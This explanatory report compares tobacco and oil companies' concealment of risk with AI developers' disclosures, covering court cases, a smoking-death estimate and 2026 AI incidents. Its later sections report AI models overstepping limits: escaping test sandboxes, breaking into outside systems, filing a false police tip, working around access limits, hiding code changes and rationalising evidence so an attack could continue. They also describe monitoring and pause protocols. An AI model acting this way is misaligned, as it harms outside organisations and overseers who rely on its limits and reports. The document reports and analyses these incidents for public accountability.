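If manufactured doubt was the main obstacle, countries where the industries were weaker should have acted much sooner. Finland and Sweden, which had little fossil fuel industry, did act early on climate, introducing carbon taxes in 1990 and 1991. But Norway, a major oil exporter, also introduced one in 1991 and applied it to its offshore oil fields. Japan, which imports nearly all its fuel, waited until 2012 and then charged only a few dollars a ton. Australia, a large coal exporter, introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it two years later.

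The Nordic taxes suggest that free-riding doesn't fully explain the delay, because these small countries acted without waiting for the large ones. Conflict over who should pay is a better fit, since Sweden soon gave its manufacturers a much lower rate. Even Nordic countries with little to fear from an oil lobby took more than a decade after the Charney report to tax carbon, so part of the delay in the United States would probably have happened without the campaigns. The continued US failure to pass a national carbon price is harder to explain without the fossil fuel lobby, although Japan shows that a government can be timid about climate policy without one.

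The link between the strength of the industry and national laws is less clear for tobacco. Norway banned tobacco advertising in 1975, while British governments kept relying on voluntary agreements with a powerful domestic industry. Yet British cigarette sales peaked in 1973 and had fallen by 29% by 1985, according to Jha's figures, while American sales were about the same in both years. Faster population growth in the United States accounts for part of the difference. The United States, home to some of the world's strongest tobacco companies, required warnings on packets before most countries did and took cigarette advertising off radio and television in 1971.

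In China, the state owns the cigarette maker. Chinese consumption more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2010, to over two trillion cigarettes a year, and Proctor writes that hundreds of millions of people there remain poorly informed about the hazards. Smoking can evidently spread without a private campaign like the American one, but China's tobacco industry is still strong, because the government profits from every packet.

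None of these countries is a reliable comparison for the United States, because American and British cigarette companies sold and lobbied all over the world, and a doctor in Oslo could read the same industry-funded research as a doctor in Boston. If doubt spread across borders, it delayed policy everywhere, and comparing countries will understate its effect. The comparisons are more useful for ruling out the extreme view that governments would have acted promptly if the companies had told the truth.

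### An estimate for American smoking deaths

Any estimate of how many Americans died because of the tobacco industry's campaign depends on assumptions that no data can settle, but a rough calculation shows which assumptions matter. It starts from a study by Holford and six colleagues, which the University of Michigan's *Millions of lives saved since surgeon general’s tobacco warning 50 years ago* (2014) summarises. They reconstructed the smoking histories of Americans born in each year since 1864 and modelled how many would have died early if the tobacco control that began in 1964 had never happened.

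1. They estimated that smoking killed 17.6 million Americans between 1964 and 2012, and that tobacco control prevented another 8 million early deaths. Without it, the total would have been 25.6 million.
2. The share of deaths prevented rose from 11% in the first decade to 48% in 2004–2012. That is 37 percentage points over the roughly 39 years between the middles of the two periods, or about 0.94 points a year.
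3. Suppose that tobacco control had begun one year earlier and progressed at the same pace. The share prevented would have been about 0.94 points higher in every year, and 0.94% of 25.6 million is about 240,000 deaths.

If policy started D years later than the evidence justified, and manufactured doubt was responsible for a share s of that delay, then

deaths from manufactured doubt ≈ 240,000 × D × s

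| Years of delay (D) | s = 10% | s = 25% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48,000 | 120,000 | 240,000 |
| 5 | 120,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 10 | 240,000 | 600,000 | 1,200,000 |

Five years is a reasonable middle assumption for the delay, because the evidence was conclusive by the end of the 1950s and the Surgeon General's report came out in 1964. Ten years would mean starting in 1954, when the first cohort results had only just appeared. The 25% share is a judgement that manufactured doubt caused a substantial part of the delay, but that addiction, doctors who smoked, tobacco-state politics and ordinary caution together caused more. These assumptions give about 300,000 early deaths. Holford and colleagues estimated that people saved by tobacco control gained 19.6 years of life on average, so 300,000 early deaths would mean nearly 6 million lost years.

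The estimated death toll varies by a factor of 25 across the table, so 300,000 is too uncertain to quote as a finding. The estimate depends on D × s, the years of delay caused by doubt alone. A delay of three months implies about 60,000 deaths, and a delay of two years implies nearly half a million.

Cigarette sales provide a rough check. If annual American sales had stayed at their 1954 level until 1963 instead of growing, people would have bought about 720 billion fewer cigarettes. Jha calculates one American death for every 984,000 cigarettes sold twenty years earlier, so the extra cigarettes caused about 730,000 deaths. If the campaign was responsible for a quarter of the growth, it caused about 180,000 of those deaths. This is lower than 300,000 but of the same order of magnitude, even though it leaves out cigarettes sold after 1963. The estimate also doesn't account for population growth,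 which would have raised sales without any campaign.

The counts of smoking deaths are uncertain too. To estimate them, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) multiplies the deaths from each disease by the fraction that smoking causes:

fraction = P(RR − 1) ÷ (P(RR − 1) + 1)

Here P is the share of people who smoke, and RR is their death rate divided by that of people who never smoked. If 20% of people smoke and die at 2.8 times the rate of people who never smoked, smoking causes 26% of deaths. The 2014 report of the U.S. Surgeon General notes that this method underestimates deaths when smoking is declining, because most people killed by smoking in a given year started 30 to 50 years earlier. The CDC estimated 444,000 deaths a year for 2000–2004, including 49,400 from secondhand smoke, while Jha's estimates for those years average about 609,000. Jha's estimates for 1964 to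 2012 total 24 million, compared with 17.6 million from Holford and colleagues. Using Jha's estimates would raise every figure in the table by about a third.

If every American smoker had quit in 1965 and nobody had started, another 1.7 million lung cancer deaths would have been avoided between 1975 and 2000, according to NIH, the US government's medical research agency. Proctor estimates that lung cancer accounts for a quarter to a third of smoking deaths, so roughly 5 to 7 million smoking deaths of all kinds would have been avoided. That is an outer limit on the deaths that delay could have caused, and even the largest figure in the table is well below it.

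The calculation probably understates the harm in one respect, because it counts only the late start of tobacco control. The industry kept fighting tobacco control after 1964, with the weak label of 1965, the ban on stronger state warnings and three more decades of denial. If tobacco control had prevented 10% more deaths in each year from 1964 to 2012, another 800,000 people would have avoided an early death. The slow pace after the Surgeon General's report may therefore have caused more deaths than the delay before it.

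## How courts brought the documents to light

Helmut Wakeham's list of carcinogens became public because a smoker's family sued, and later lawsuits led to the release of millions of other tobacco documents. Most of the well-known oil company documents came from archives and journalists instead. Oil companies have argued for years that many of the lawsuits against them should end before they have to hand over documents.

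### How a lawsuit forces disclosure

An American civil suit usually runs as follows:

1. The plaintiff files a complaint setting out what the company did and which law it broke.
2. The company asks the judge to dismiss the case. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy.
3. If the case survives, discovery begins. Each side can demand the other's relevant documents and question its witnesses under oath, and the judge can punish a company that refuses.
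4. The company can withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers, but it has to list them. It loses this protection for exchanges that furthered a crime or fraud.
5. Documents that lawyers use at trial generally become public. The rest often stay under a confidentiality order, and a settlement can keep them there.

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954, and for four decades the companies paid no damages. They blamed smokers for choosing to smoke and outspent their opponents. Lawyers for the family of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker who died of lung cancer, obtained internal papers, including Wakeham's. In 1988 a jury awarded the family $400,000, the first such award against a cigarette maker. An appeals court overturned it, and the family eventually dropped the case.

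In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal labelling law barred claims that cigarette advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, but not claims that tobacco companies had lied. Later plaintiffs could therefore still sue for fraud.

### The leak and the Minnesota case

Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's documents. In May 1994 newspapers began reporting on them, and someone anonymously sent about 4,000 pages to Stanton Glantz at the University of California, San Francisco. Brown & Williamson went to court to get the pages back and lost. In July 1995 the university put the documents online, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published the first detailed studies of them, including *Nicotine and addiction* and *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*.

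States had meanwhile begun suing to recover the money they had spent on treating smokers, so the companies could not answer that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, sued with a health insurer in August 1994, and one of his main aims was to give the public access to the companies' documents.

His lawyers obtained more than 30 million pages. They also demanded the indexes that the companies' lawyers had compiled for earlier cases, because it would have been very hard to find anything without them. The judge ruled that the companies had used lawyers to further a fraud, so they had to surrender about 39,000 documents they had claimed were privileged. The case settled in May 1998, just before the jury was due to deliberate. The companies agreed to pay more than $6 billion and to open their document stores to the public. Public access mattered most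 to historians, because an ordinary settlement would have left most of the pages sealed.

### The Master Settlement Agreement

In November 1998 the four largest cigarette makers settled with the 46 states that had not already made their own deals. The companies promised to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to keep paying after that. They also accepted limits on advertising, including a ban on billboards and cartoon characters, and agreed to post their litigation documents online.

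The agreement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023, *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?*). The Frank Statement had announced the first of these bodies in 1954.

The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and they recovered much of the cost by raising prices. Higher prices discouraged smoking, but the states spent only a few per cent of the money they received on tobacco control. The payments also rise and fall with cigarette sales, which gives state governments a reason to want sales to continue.

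### Judge Kessler's racketeering judgment

The federal government sued in 1999 under a racketeering law, written mainly against organised crime, that lets a court stop a continuing criminal scheme. After a nine-month trial, Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006 that the main cigarette makers had conspired for half a century to deceive the public. Besides the denials about cancer, she found that they had:

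- denied that nicotine was addictive while designing cigarettes to deliver enough of it to sustain addiction;
- sold "light" cigarettes as less harmful although they knew that smokers compensated by inhaling more;
- marketed to teenagers while denying it;
- disputed the dangers of secondhand smoke that they acknowledged internally;
- destroyed or concealed documents to protect themselves in court.

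These findings carry more weight than a historian's reading of the same papers because the companies could cross-examine witnesses and call their own. An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009.

The remedies were much weaker than the findings. The government had asked for $280 billion in past profits, but in 2005 the appeals court held that the racketeering law allowed only measures to prevent future violations. Kessler therefore could not make the companies pay for past harm or fund the national quit-smoking programme the government wanted. She banned them from describing cigarettes with words such as "light", required them to keep their document websites running longer, and ordered them to publish corrective statements about what they had misrepresented.

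The companies spent years appealing the wording of those statements. They persuaded the appeals court to remove a sentence saying they had deliberately deceived the public. The first corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, eleven years after the judgment, and signs reached shops only in 2023. A court suspended the ban on the word "light" during the appeal, and Congress banned the word in the 2009 tobacco law before the companies had exhausted their appeals.

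Kessler also forbade American tobacco companies to recreate the three dissolved bodies in form or function. In 2017 Philip Morris International, which sells cigarettes outside the United States, set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World with close to $1 billion in funding. The foundation called itself independent, but Matthes and colleagues describe it as a front group. They also found that Philip Morris International and British American Tobacco had taken part in 213 scientific events between 2012 and 2021. The companies rarely sponsored these events and listed them on their own websites, whereas the industry kept its consultants secret in the 1990s.

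### How long the documents stayed hidden

For the best-known documents, the gap between writing and publication was usually about three decades or more:

| Document | Written | Public | Years | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teague's cancer survey (R.J. Reynolds) | 1953 | 1990s | about 40 | Lawsuits |
| Wakeham's list of carcinogens (Philip Morris) | 1961 | 1988 | 27 | Lawsuit |
| Yeaman's memo on addiction (Brown & Williamson) | 1963 | 1994 | 31 | Leak |
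| Black's briefing to managers (Exxon) | 1977 | 2015 | 38 | Journalists |
| Primer on global warming (Exxon) | 1982 | 2015 | 33 | Journalists |
| *The Greenhouse Effect* (Shell) | 1988 | 2018 | 30 | Journalist |
| Draft primer (Global Climate Coalition) | 1995 | 2009 | 14 | Lawsuit |

The table includes only documents that came out, not those that companies destroyed or still hold. The delay also made the documents less useful. By 1994, a smoker could learn nothing about cancer from Yeaman that the Surgeon General had not announced thirty years earlier. The documents were by then mainly useful for assigning blame and judging what the companies said next.

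### New York's case against ExxonMobil

New York's attorney general began investigating ExxonMobil in 2015, soon after journalists published the company's early climate research. The lawsuit that followed in 2018 dealt more narrowly with what ExxonMobil had told investors. The company had said it allowed for future climate policy by assuming a rising price on carbon, up to $80 a ton by 2040 in rich countries. The state alleged that the company often used lower figures when planning particular projects, which made the projects look more profitable.

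ExxonMobil answered that it used the higher number to estimate how all future climate policies would affect demand for oil and gas, and the lower one to estimate the taxes on a particular project's own emissions. In December 2019 Justice Barry Ostrager accepted this and ruled for the company. He found that the state had not shown that any statement would have misled a reasonable investor, even though New York's law did not require the state to prove intent.

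ExxonMobil's victory does not clear it of misleading the public about climate science, because the state did not ask the court to decide that. Ostrager wrote that the case was about securities fraud, not climate change, and that he was not absolving the company of responsibility for its emissions. But the result shows that an investigation with access to millions of pages can still end in a weak case.

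### Suncor v. Boulder

The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor in 2018. They want damages for local harm from climate change, such as worse wildfires, and allege that the companies played down the danger despite their own research. The case has not gone to trial. Colorado's courts refused to stop it, and the companies appealed to the US Supreme Court, which heard arguments on 5 October 2026. The dispute there is over whether federal law blocks the suit, not whether the companies deceived anyone.

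Kannon Shanmugam, the companies' lawyer, mainly argued that the structure of the Constitution leaves pollution that crosses state borders to federal law alone, and that Congress, in the Clean Air Act, gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) the job of regulating it. He warned that a win for Boulder would let some 90,000 municipalities make energy policy by asking juries for "catastrophic damages", according to ABC News' *Justices divided over climate change case and liability for oil producers* (2026). The Trump administration supported the companies.

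Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that the case "is not about emissions" but about deception. He argued that states have always let residents sue over harm that starts elsewhere, such as damage in Colorado from a computer virus released in California. Former heads of the EPA from both parties similarly argued in a brief that the Clean Air Act limits emissions, not marketing, and expressly keeps a role for the states. *Climate Deception Suit Comes To The Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) sets out their case sympathetically. Boulder also argued that the Supreme Court should not hear the case yet, because no state court has issued a final judgment.

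The deception argument is a good answer on the Clean Air Act, but emissions still matter to the case. Boulder wants compensation for damage from warming, so it would have to show that deception led people to burn more fuel and that the extra warming made its losses worse. Even Justice Elena Kagan, who seemed sympathetic, suggested that Boulder's theory depended on excessive emissions. The link between deception and damage would be very hard to prove, for the same reasons that it is hard to say how much delay the campaigns caused. But plaintiffs are normally allowed to take a claim to trial even if it is hard to prove and they may lose. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports a related point from Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who thought the companies' objection to suits over out-of-state conduct was close to a test of causation, which a state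 court could settle by examining the facts.

Kagan also compared the case with the tobacco and opioid lawsuits and asked whether federal law should have blocked those too. Shanmugam answered that they involved more specific harm and no air or water pollution. The pollution difference matters more legally. Justice Brett Kavanaugh said the Court's earlier decisions "make crystal clear" that interstate pollution is a federal matter. The 1992 Cipollone ruling helps Boulder by analogy because the Court let fraud claims survive, but that ruling depended on the wording of the cigarette labelling law.

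The administration's own policy complicates the companies' position. In 2026 the EPA said it had no power to regulate greenhouse gases under the Clean Air Act, while government lawyers told the Court that the same act stops states from acting. Justice Neil Gorsuch wondered whether this meant that "nobody can sue at all". The government's lawyer replied that Congress had already addressed the issue through renewable fuel standards, according to Roll Call's *State climate suits face skeptical Supreme Court* (2026).

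Roll Call reported that a majority of the justices seemed to doubt Boulder's case, while ABC News reported that the Court seemed divided. Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, so a 4–4 tie is possible. A tie would let the case continue in Colorado. The Court could also decide that it has no jurisdiction yet, which would let the case continue there for now. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, and one is likely by the end of June 2027.

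*Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the ruling, while Roll Call reports several dozen. A broad win for the companies would probably end most of these claims before discovery and remove the best chance of a climate archive comparable to the tobacco one.

### The social media trials

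Lawyers suing social media companies have modeled their cases closely on the tobacco lawsuits. They argue that the companies designed an addictive product, knew from their own research that it harmed children, and hid this. The main legal obstacle is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs therefore base their claims on design features, such as endless scrolling, rather than on what users post.

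On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A New Mexico jury had decided against Meta the day before, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July.

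Meta's internal research first became widely known through a leak in 2021, when a former employee, Frances Haugen, gave journalists company slides. One slide from 2019 said that Instagram worsened body image problems for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that on most other subjects in the survey, more girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. The public learned of this research within about two years, while Yeaman's memo took three decades to become public.

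Discovery then produced more internal documents. In a filing that became public in November 2025, school districts alleged that Meta had dropped a 2020 study after people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The filing quoted an employee who feared that keeping quiet about the results would resemble what tobacco companies had done. Meta said it had stopped the study because the method was flawed. That is plausible, since participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better. But Meta could have repeated the study with a better design.

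Four states put Meta on trial in federal court in Oakland on 18 August 2026, alleging that it knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger (Ruwitch, *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*, 2026). Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle the claims of 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The deal came before Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was expected to testify, so the jury never heard from him.

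The comparison with tobacco is weakest on the science. Doctors had shown that smoking causes lung cancer before most of the tobacco companies' internal documents became public, whereas researchers still disagree about how much social media harms young people's mental health. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the verdicts rest on a premise that experts reject, and that lawyers have relabelled editorial choices as product defects to avoid Section 230. Even if internal research shows that Meta's staff were worried, it does not by itself prove that Instagram caused a particular person's illness.

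### Lawsuits against AI developers

Families have brought similar product claims over chatbots. In a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined in May 2025 to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. The parties later settled. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

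Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. He brought ten consumer-protection counts and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, according to Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026). He accuses the company of spurring young people to crime and violence. Judging by Raine's case, OpenAI may answer that users ignored its rules and warnings, and that ChatGPT did not cause what they did.

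In September Uthmeier asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without guardrails from a third party (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). He cited alleged incidents of OpenAI's systems breaking into outside servers and government websites, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton (2026), *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The request to restrict development goes well beyond the usual consumer case because it concerns how a company builds future products as well as how it sells existing ones.

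Uthmeier also says OpenAI has admitted that it cannot regulate its own technology, according to *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (Perry, 2026). That is his description of the company's position, but it points to a difference from tobacco. Minnesota needed years of discovery to show what cigarette makers believed, while a state suing an AI developer can start by quoting the developer's public warnings. Those warnings may help the developer answer a charge of concealment, but they also make it harder to deny that it foresaw the harm, which gives its lawyers a reason to want it to publish less.

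## What AI developers disclose about risk and what they hold back

Florida's attorney general could quote OpenAI's own warnings because AI developers publish a great deal about the dangers of their products. They have three kinds of knowledge: faults measured in tests, past incidents, and forecasts of catastrophe. The test results and incidents resemble what cigarette makers knew about smoke, since a developer can count a model's harmful actions much as Wakeham's staff counted carcinogens. The forecasts are closer to Exxon's temperature projections, but no agreed theory supports the AI forecasts.

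### Faults measured in tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the safety tests the company ran before release. It also includes, for the first time, a detailed alignment assessment, which looks for signs that a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Anthropic also publishes a broader risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

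Some of the published results are unflattering. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) describes a February 2026 report in which Anthropic said that two of its models had, in certain tests, knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons in small ways. When testers told the newer model to pursue one narrow goal, it seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive others. In July Anthropic published case studies of AI agents altering records and hiding changes to computer code. Philip Morris would have done the equivalent if it had published Wakeham's list of carcinogens in 1961, while it was selling the cigarettes.

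Developers choose which tests to run and often invent the scenarios used in them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a test in which Claude kept raising the alarm about a failed safety check after a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told it to stop. The Bureau asked what such scenarios can prove and how company incentives affect them. The lead researcher answered that the findings still expose serious gaps in control and accountability.

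Artificial tests can exaggerate a model's faults or miss them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that when staff began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models had compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it. Anthropic then checked its own records. Nine days later, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access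 to three organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had given them one.

The July report was incomplete and partly wrong. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model wrote and did, but had missed some. In August, while gathering files for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

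On 9 September Anthropic also withdrew its explanation of the first three cases. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Researchers then replayed the worst case, involving Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence that they were real was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

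In July, Anthropic blamed a faulty set-up, which was more comfortable than blaming its model, so publishing the correction is fair evidence of good faith. But outsiders could hardly have corrected the first account, because Anthropic held the transcripts. It has since released the transcript from the worst case and agreed to give METR wide access for eight weeks, with an option to extend.

The January incident also shows that a company can hold evidence for months without knowing it. Anthropic did not have foreknowledge, because nobody there had drawn a conclusion from the transcripts, but a company that avoids reading its own records can stay ignorant indefinitely. Anthropic checked its records only after a competitor's disclosure, though it then checked them much more thoroughly than it had to.

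Outside testers can sometimes report an incident without waiting for the developer. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 9 October Anthropic reported some less serious actions that Claude had taken during evaluations and everyday use by staff. Among other things, the model had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around limits on access to data. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are reasonable grounds for omitting the names, but readers mostly have to take the company's word that the harm was minimal.

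One of the affected organisations, the Philadelphia police, did speak publicly. On 18 July Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model filled in a form on a site about unsolved murders to say it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip went into the spam records and never reached the police, so it did little damage. But Anthropic did not notify the police until 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*.

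That is a delay of 81 days. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that police complained nobody had informed them for months. The dates alone do not show how much of the delay came from slow detection and how much from slow reporting. Only slow reporting would mean that the company held back something it knew. Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

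OpenAI has faced heavier criticism for delay. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, its agents hijacked a German wiki site, and the company reportedly knew for months before independent researchers revealed it. OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosure, and by early October it had alerted more than 100 organisations to "misaligned agent activity". If the report about the wiki is right, this case is the closest of these to the tobacco record, because the company knew and outsiders had to find out on their own, although it falls far short of the tobacco industry's four decades of denial.

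### OpenAI's pauses

After the July pause in staff access, OpenAI stopped some of its own work twice more in 2026. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, it announced new automated monitoring and a two-week pause in some training. The monitors should alert safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff cannot confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they have to pause the run, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). These deadlines don't cover when OpenAI tells anyone outside the company.

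The September pause was broader. An agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. The company then stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. It reports that the company's most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also has to pass one review before staff can use it and another before release.

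Outsiders depend on the company for most of these details. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in late October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its pause in place until independent oversight exists. OpenAI says the September pause had ended about four weeks earlier, so the members either did not know it had ended or wanted a new one.

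Anthropic did not announce a similar pause in August. It argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three weeks later it acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. The two statements are compatible, because the incidents happened in tests that deliberately ran without the safeguards on its commercial products. But the failure of those checks is a good reason to be cautious about Anthropic's claim that its safeguards work.

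### Forecasts without an agreed theory

Chief executives of AI developers signed the May 2023 statement on extinction, though Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not. The statement gave no probability, no date and no account of how AI might cause extinction. Exxon's 1982 primer gave a date by which atmospheric carbon dioxide would double, a range for the resulting warming, and a mechanism that physicists could check.

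Exxon's scientists and their critics could agree on how much extra heat a given amount of carbon dioxide would trap while arguing about how strongly the climate would respond. AI researchers have no comparable formula for calculating the chance of a disaster from a model's measured faults. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for developers to write structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before continuing a major training run. OpenAI acknowledges that such arguments would be hard to make as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexities emerge at each level of AI capability.

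Developers' assessments of particular models have the same weakness. In a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic argued that its models of that summer posed no significant risk of contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions. Axios reported that by February 2026 Anthropic was calling the risk low but not negligible. Nobody could give these assessments the kind of skill score that Supran and colleagues gave Exxon's projections, because almost any outcome short of a disaster is consistent with them.

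The incidents of 2026 partly support the forecasts. People who warned of losing control of AI expected models to act outside the limits their developers set, and models have now done so. Anthropic wrote that its four cases had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known faults could be. But in those cases it found no model that worked with others, tried to evade oversight or pursued a goal beyond the exercise, and the most serious forecasts depend on such behaviour.

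An executive who signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI and now plays down that risk may have honestly changed their mind, since the question is unsettled. A company would be doing what cigarette makers did if it denied a fault that its own staff had repeatedly measured.

### Secrecy terms and unpublished research

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company or mentioning the agreement. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned, as the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that May. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat, but Vox then published company documents he had signed that allowed OpenAI to take back equity. OpenAI said it had never done so, and it dropped the terms.

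In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they were concerned about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using contracts to block criticism about risk, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

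The dispute over outside contacts resumed around the beginning of October 2026, when OpenAI fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers replied in a public letter that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

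Nolan notes that the public did not know exactly what the fired employees had shared, though some of it reportedly concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company has good reason to protect that information, so the firings do not prove that OpenAI was punishing whistleblowers. But Korbak says he had been the company's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Researchers who work with outside evaluators may now wonder which conversations could get them fired.

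Insiders have also accused developers of withholding research. In December 2025 Wired reported that two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left as the company grew more guarded about publishing work on AI's economic harms. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research. Earlier that year the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months and had become reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than competitors'. DeepMind said its rules preserved researchers' ability to publish.

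If these accounts are accurate, the companies were doing something close to biased production, because readers would see the favourable studies and not the others. But both accounts rest largely on unnamed insiders, and a company can delay a paper just to keep a technique from its rivals.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

The public knows least about the models that developers use themselves but have not released. Researchers need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, whereas Wynder and Graham could test cigarettes without a manufacturer's help. According to Axios, Altman said in August 2026 that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". One of the models in Anthropic's four incidents was an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5.

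OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to assessing the risks of the models it has released. It covers internally used models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might evade oversight.

When developers do invite outsiders to investigate, they set the terms. OpenAI gave METR and another research group, Redwood Research, six days to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Nolan reports criticism that METR had too little time and access.

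Testers may not see everything in a released model either. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 would be deliberately less effective at helping people build the most advanced AI models, and that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the passage on his blog. Anthropic was open about the policy, and wanted to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. But an outside tester who gets a poor answer on such a task cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or a hidden safeguard has weakened it.

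### What the law requires and whom it protects

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted, it requires these larger companies to:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk;
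- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, including what part outside evaluators played;
- send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

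The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

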